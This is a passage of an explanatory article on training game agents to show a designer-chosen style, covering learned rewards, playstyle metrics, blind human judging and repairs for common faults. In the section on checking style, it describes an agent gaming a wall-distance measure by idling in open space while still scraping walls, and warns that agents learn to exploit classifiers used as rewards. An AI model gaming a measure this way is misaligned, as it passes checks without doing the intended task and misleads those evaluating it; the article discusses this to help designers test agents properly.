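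A studio can use different kinds of reward for different styles. A reward model trained on comparisons could be one of the terms in Sony's formula, so a character could have a written setting for distance from the player and a learned one for boisterousness. Ahlberg and colleagues already combine learned rewards this way, using discriminators as the terms. A program can recalculate a learned reward for old recordings as easily as a written one, so the relabelling would still work.

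The designer can infer the settings from demonstrations or comparisons instead of finding them by hand. *Promptable Behaviors* (2023) tests this for an agent that takes reward weights as an input. It scores the inferred weights by their cosine similarity to an expert's, which is 1 when the two sets have the same proportions. A single demonstration reached 0.71, and comparisons between groups of trajectories reached up to 0.94. Because the policy has already learned to act under different weights, the demonstration or comparisons only have to identify a setting, which the designer can then adjust by hand.

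## Checking that the agent has the style

A high style reward doesn't show that the agent has the style, because training favors any behavior that scores well on that reward, even if it lacks the style. The designer needs tests that weren't used in training, and people to watch how the agent behaves.

### How a measurement can improve without the style

Microsoft Research checked its navigation agent by its mean distance from the nearest wall, which the team called a simple approximation of the target style. An agent can raise this mean while touching the walls as much as before. Suppose the original agent scrapes along the walls and reaches the goal in 10 seconds, at an average of 0.2 metres from the nearest wall. After training, it takes the same route but first waits for four seconds in an open area three metres from any wall. Its mean distance rises to (10 × 0.2 + 4 × 3) / 14, or 1.0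 metre, which is higher than the 0.8 metres for the central route in the earlier examples. It arrives after 14 seconds, so with a time limit of 15 seconds it passes both the style test and the task test.

Counting the seconds spent in contact with a wall would detect this agent, but not one that follows the wall at a distance of 20 centimetres. Comparing the distances to the left and right walls would detect the second agent. An agent that zigzags through the gap could still pass that test if the distances are averaged. Each measurement rules out one way of missing the style, so the designer needs several, and somebody still has to watch the agent.

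A bot can be the closest to people on one measurement and still seem the least human to those who watch it. *Learning to Move Like Professional Counter-Strike Players* (2024) compared human play in the team shooter *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive* with three kinds of bot: one trained on professional matches, one that followed hand-written rules and the one that comes with the game. It measured how far each bot's statistics were from those of people, so lower numbers are better. The game's own bot was the closest in how long players survived (1.1, against 4.9 for the trained bot) but the farthest in where they went on the map (15.2, against 8.2). Fifteen evaluators who watched recordings ranked it the least human.

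### Writing the tests before training

*The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (2025) points out that it is hard to build a human-like agent without first setting precise criteria for judging it. Writing the criteria before training also makes it harder for the designer to lower the standard later to fit whatever the agent does. For the central route, the tests might look like this, with pass marks that are only illustrations:

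| Quality | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| No scraping | Contact with a wall | None in 60 runs from each starting point |
| Central route | Distance to the nearer wall in a gap | At least 35% of the gap's width in 9 passages out of 10 |
| Task | Arrival at the goal | At least 95% of runs, and at most 30% slower than the unstyled agent |
| Visible style | Blind choice between styled and unstyled clips | Styled clip chosen in at least 28 of 40 pairs |
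| Right strength | Designer's verdict of "too little", "right" or "too much" | "Right" for at least 16 of 20 clips |

The first test needs 60 runs from each starting point, not 60 in total. Suppose there are four starting points, and the agent scrapes in 5% of its runs from one of them and never from the other three. If the 60 runs are spread evenly, only 15 begin at that one point, and there is a 46% chance that the agent scrapes in none of them. With 60 runs from that point, the chance falls to 5%.

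The engineer should also reserve two or three levels, and at least one starting point in each familiar level, for testing. None of these should appear in training or in the designer's comparisons, demonstrations or labels. The unseen levels should differ in ways that matter to the style, since several different rewards can fit the designer's input from a single map. If the designer finds a fault in an unseen level and corrects the agent there, that level becomes part of training, and the engineer needs a new one for the next test.

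### Measuring playstyle

Some styles are hard to break down into contact times and distances. If the designer has recorded a demonstration, a program can instead measure how closely the agent's play resembles it.

Two players are rarely in exactly the same situation, so their choices are hard to compare directly. *An Unsupervised Video Game Playstyle Metric via State Discretization* (Lin, Chiu and Wu, 2021) solves this with a network that sorts game screens into about a million possible groups, called discrete states, so that two recordings are likely to share some. For each shared state, the method compares how often the two players chose each action, then averages the differences into a playstyle distance.

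In this invented example, the designer and the agent each choose ten times between going forward, turning left and turning right. The wall is on the left.

| State | Designer's visits | Designer's actions (forward, left, right) | Agent's visits | Agent's actions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Entering the gap | 4 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.71 |
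| Beside the wall | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.41 |

The difference is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps between the frequencies. Beside the wall, for example, it is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or 1.41. The average weighted by the designer's visits is 0.4 × 0.71 + 0.1 × 1.41 = 0.42. The average weighted by the agent's visits is 0.2 × 0.71 + 0.5 × 1.41 = 0.85. The playstyle distance is the mean of these two averages, 0.64.

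Lin and colleagues usually ignore states that either player visited only once, because one visit says little about a player's habits. In the example, this removes the state beside the wall and lowers the distance to 0.30. The agent seems much closer to the designer because the calculation leaves out the scraping. A designer who plays well seldom visits the states where the agent goes wrong, so the recording should include a few runs that begin in those states.

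To test the distance, the researchers asked six people to drive in a racing game and keep their own habits, such as when they used the speed boost or whether they drove on grass. The program matched new recordings to the right driver 93% to nearly 100% of the time, depending on the habit, compared with 17% for guessing. With 25 computer drivers that differed only in target speed and unsteadiness, it was right 70% of the time, compared with 4% for guessing.

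The distance ignores states that only one player visited, so it can miss differences in style. Two recordings may share few states because the players' styles take them to different places, or because the game is random. Lin's later dissertation, *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a similarity score that counts the unshared states as complete mismatches. It divides each difference by the average difference, converts the result d to e^−d, adds these values up and divides the sum by the number of states that either player visited. The differences in the example become 0, 1 and 2, which convert to 1, 0.37 and 0.14 and add up to 1.50. If the two recordings contain five distinct states, the similarity is 1.50 / 5, or 0.30. Starting both players from the same saved positions reduces the mismatch caused by chance.

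A similarity of 0.30 between the styled agent and the designer means little by itself. To interpret it, the engineer can also compare two recordings of the designer with each other, and the unstyled agent with the designer. If those scores are 0.60 and 0.20, the styled agent is a quarter of the way from the unstyled agent's score to the designer's. Even a perfect score would show only that the agent plays like the recording, including any habits the designer didn't intend.

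### How people judge movement

The best-studied judgement of an agent's style is whether it moves like a person. In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) showed 60 Microsoft employees pairs of videos from a 3D game, with both characters in each pair heading for the same place. When a pair showed one human player and one agent, the employees correctly identified the human 84% of the time for one agent and 77% for another.

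Both groups of 30 judges also compared the two agents directly. Both favoured the same agent as more human-like, but one group chose it in 78% of these comparisons and the other in 62%, although the researchers had matched the clips. The researchers suspect that the other videos each group had seen affected its answers. A studio comparing two versions of an agent should therefore show every judge the same mixture of clips.

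Milani and colleagues repeated the test with 192 people recruited online, who each judged six pairs. An agent passed if the 95% confidence interval for the judges' median accuracy included 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. Their improved agent passed convincingly, but this criterion can be too easy to meet in a small study. If judges identify the person in 14 of 20 pairs, the interval runs from roughly 48% to 85%, so an agent that people recognise 70% of the time could pass.

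The judges most often explained their choices by how smoothly the character moved, how it responded to its surroundings and whether it seemed to have a goal. Their confidence didn't reflect their accuracy, since they reported the same median uncertainty about an agent they usually detected as about the one they couldn't distinguish from a person. Experience with games didn't make them significantly more accurate, perhaps because everybody knows what walking looks like. Experts may be more useful for judging complex play. In the Counter-Strike study, experts noticed that the trained bots jittered back and forth and rechecked areas they had already cleared.

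Milani and colleagues asked judges which character moved more like a human would in the real world, but some misread the question as asking how a person would control a game character. In a sample of 53 explanations, 11 clearly referred to game playing, only 2 to real-world movement, and the rest were ambiguous. A designer should ask about the style directly, for example "Which guard is more cautious?", and say whether the guard should resemble a real guard or a skilled player.

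A program can't yet replace these judges. Devlin and colleagues trained six classifiers to tell people from agents, and the best were right 85% of the time on new players and newly trained agents. Another, which looked at routes drawn on a map, did better than these on familiar players but scored only 58% on new ones. All six were poor at predicting which of two agents people would find more human-like, which is much closer to what a designer needs to know. The team also advises against using such classifiers as rewards, because agents can learn to exploit them.

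### Comparing the agents blind

To test a style, the designer can adapt the same procedure by pairing clips of the styled agent with clips of the unstyled one. Both clips in a pair should have the same starting point and goal, and a program should pick the runs at random and randomise which side each appears on. The clips shouldn't contain other cues to which agent is which. Devlin and colleagues cut the last one to three seconds from the human videos because the players stood still while stopping the recording. The styled agent is often slower, so both clips should be equally long. The designer can also include a few pairs that show the unstyled agent twice, to check whether judges favour one side of the screen.

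Judges should choose the styled agent much more than half the time, whereas in a human-likeness test about half is a good result. If they choose it in 28 of 40 pairs, the true rate is probably between 55% and 82%, assuming the judgements are independent. Forty answers from four people are weaker evidence than forty from forty people. The designer shouldn't be the only judge, because they have watched the agent for hours.

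If a styled agent wins a comparison with the unstyled agent, its style is visible but may still not be good enough. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), 15 people played against three kinds of agent. Nine found the agent guided by a language model the most human-like, five chose an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent and one chose a behaviour tree. But when participants rated how human-like each agent was, none scored above the neutral point. The designer therefore also judges separately whether the style is strong enough.

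Judges should watch recordings of the agent before anyone relies on their impressions from play. In the Counter-Strike study, experts who played with and against the bots became too engrossed in the game to assess how the others moved. But players will meet the character during play, so a style that is obvious on video may still need to be strengthened.

### Measuring the task separately

A score that combines style with task success can hide task failures when the style is good. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025) restricted a simulated robot hand to short movement sequences learned from human recordings. Nineteen evaluators mistook the best of the restricted agents for a person in 39% of pairs, compared with 24% for the same algorithm without the restriction. But with the restriction, the algorithm's average success rate over four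 tasks fell from 68% to 52%.

In a nail-hammering task, one of the restricted agents scored 0.92 for the similarity of its actions to human ones, where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is as similar as people are to one another. It never completed the task. A refined version in *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (2026) scored 0.94 and succeeded 87% of the time. Because the similarity scores hardly differ, the success rate is needed to tell which agent can do the task.

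An agent's average time can also be misleading if it includes only successful runs. Suppose the unstyled agent needs 8, 10, 12 and 20 seconds from four starting points, an average of 12.5. The styled agent needs 10, 12 and 14 seconds from the first three and never arrives from the fourth. Its successful runs average 12 seconds, so it looks faster, although it is two seconds slower from each of those three points. The engineer should report the success rate first and then compare times from the same starting point.

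### From symptom to repair

When the agent fails a test, more of the same input may not help. The table lists five common faults and the kind of input suited to correcting each. These suggestions follow from how the methods work, but nobody has compared them in an experiment.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy | Input needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style absent from some starting positions | The agent almost never showed the style there, so training had nothing to reinforce | Show the style from those positions and balance practice between all of them | Demonstration |
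| Style vanishes in new levels | The reward model learned another trait that accompanied the style in the old levels | Judge clips from a level where the two traits come apart | Comparison |
| Exaggerated style | The style weight is too high, or the designer always chose the more extreme clip | Lower the weight, then pair moderate clips with extreme ones | None at first, then comparison |
| Copied mistakes | The recordings contain pauses, overshoots or clumsy steering | Mark the mistakes, cut them out of the recordings and retrain | Annotation |
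| Flickering between actions | Two actions look almost equally good, so tiny changes decide between them | Penalise abrupt changes of action | None at first, then annotation |

**Missing starting positions** were the problem with the right-hand pad in *Bleeding Edge*. Once the agent has a few good examples, the engineer can keep using them in training. Capobianco and colleagues stored moments that displayed each style in a separate table and drew on all the tables in every round of learning, so that common situations didn't crowd out rare ones. A studio could similarly keep a table for each starting position, but if the agent has no good runs from a position, someone has to provide a demonstration first.

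**New levels.** Before collecting more input, the designer should compare ten pairs of clips from the new level and check whether the reward model ranks each pair the same way. If it usually does, the reward is probably sound and the agent needs practice in more levels. If it doesn't, the designer can start retraining the reward model with those ten comparisons. An agent trained by cloning has no reward model to check, so it needs demonstrations in the new level.

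An agent can exaggerate the style. In the extreme case, an agent meant to keep away from walls abandons its goal to stand far from them. The quickest fix is to lower the weight on the style reward or tighten the time limit. If the agent still overdoes the style, the reward model's training data may contain no evidence that there can be too much of it. A designer who always preferred the clip with the agent farther from the wall can correct this by choosing a clip at one metre over one at three.

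If the agent copies a mistake from a recorded demonstration, such as a pause, the designer needs to cut it from the recording as well as label it bad. Otherwise a discriminator will keep rewarding the pause while the label penalises it. If the designer makes the same mistake in every recording, cutting it may leave too little to learn from, and the designer then has to record a new demonstration.

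An agent that chooses left or right at random ten times a second changes direction about five times a second. To check whether random choice is causing this flickering, the engineer can first make the agent always take its most probable action. If the flickering stops, random choice was the cause. If it continues, a penalty for abrupt changes may help, and *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* also lists limits on reaction time and movement speed as ways to make agents more human-like. These measures can suppress sudden movements that the designer wants, such as a guard's startled turn. In that case, the designer can label examples of both flickering and wanted sudden movements, provided that the reward model's input includes the last few actions.
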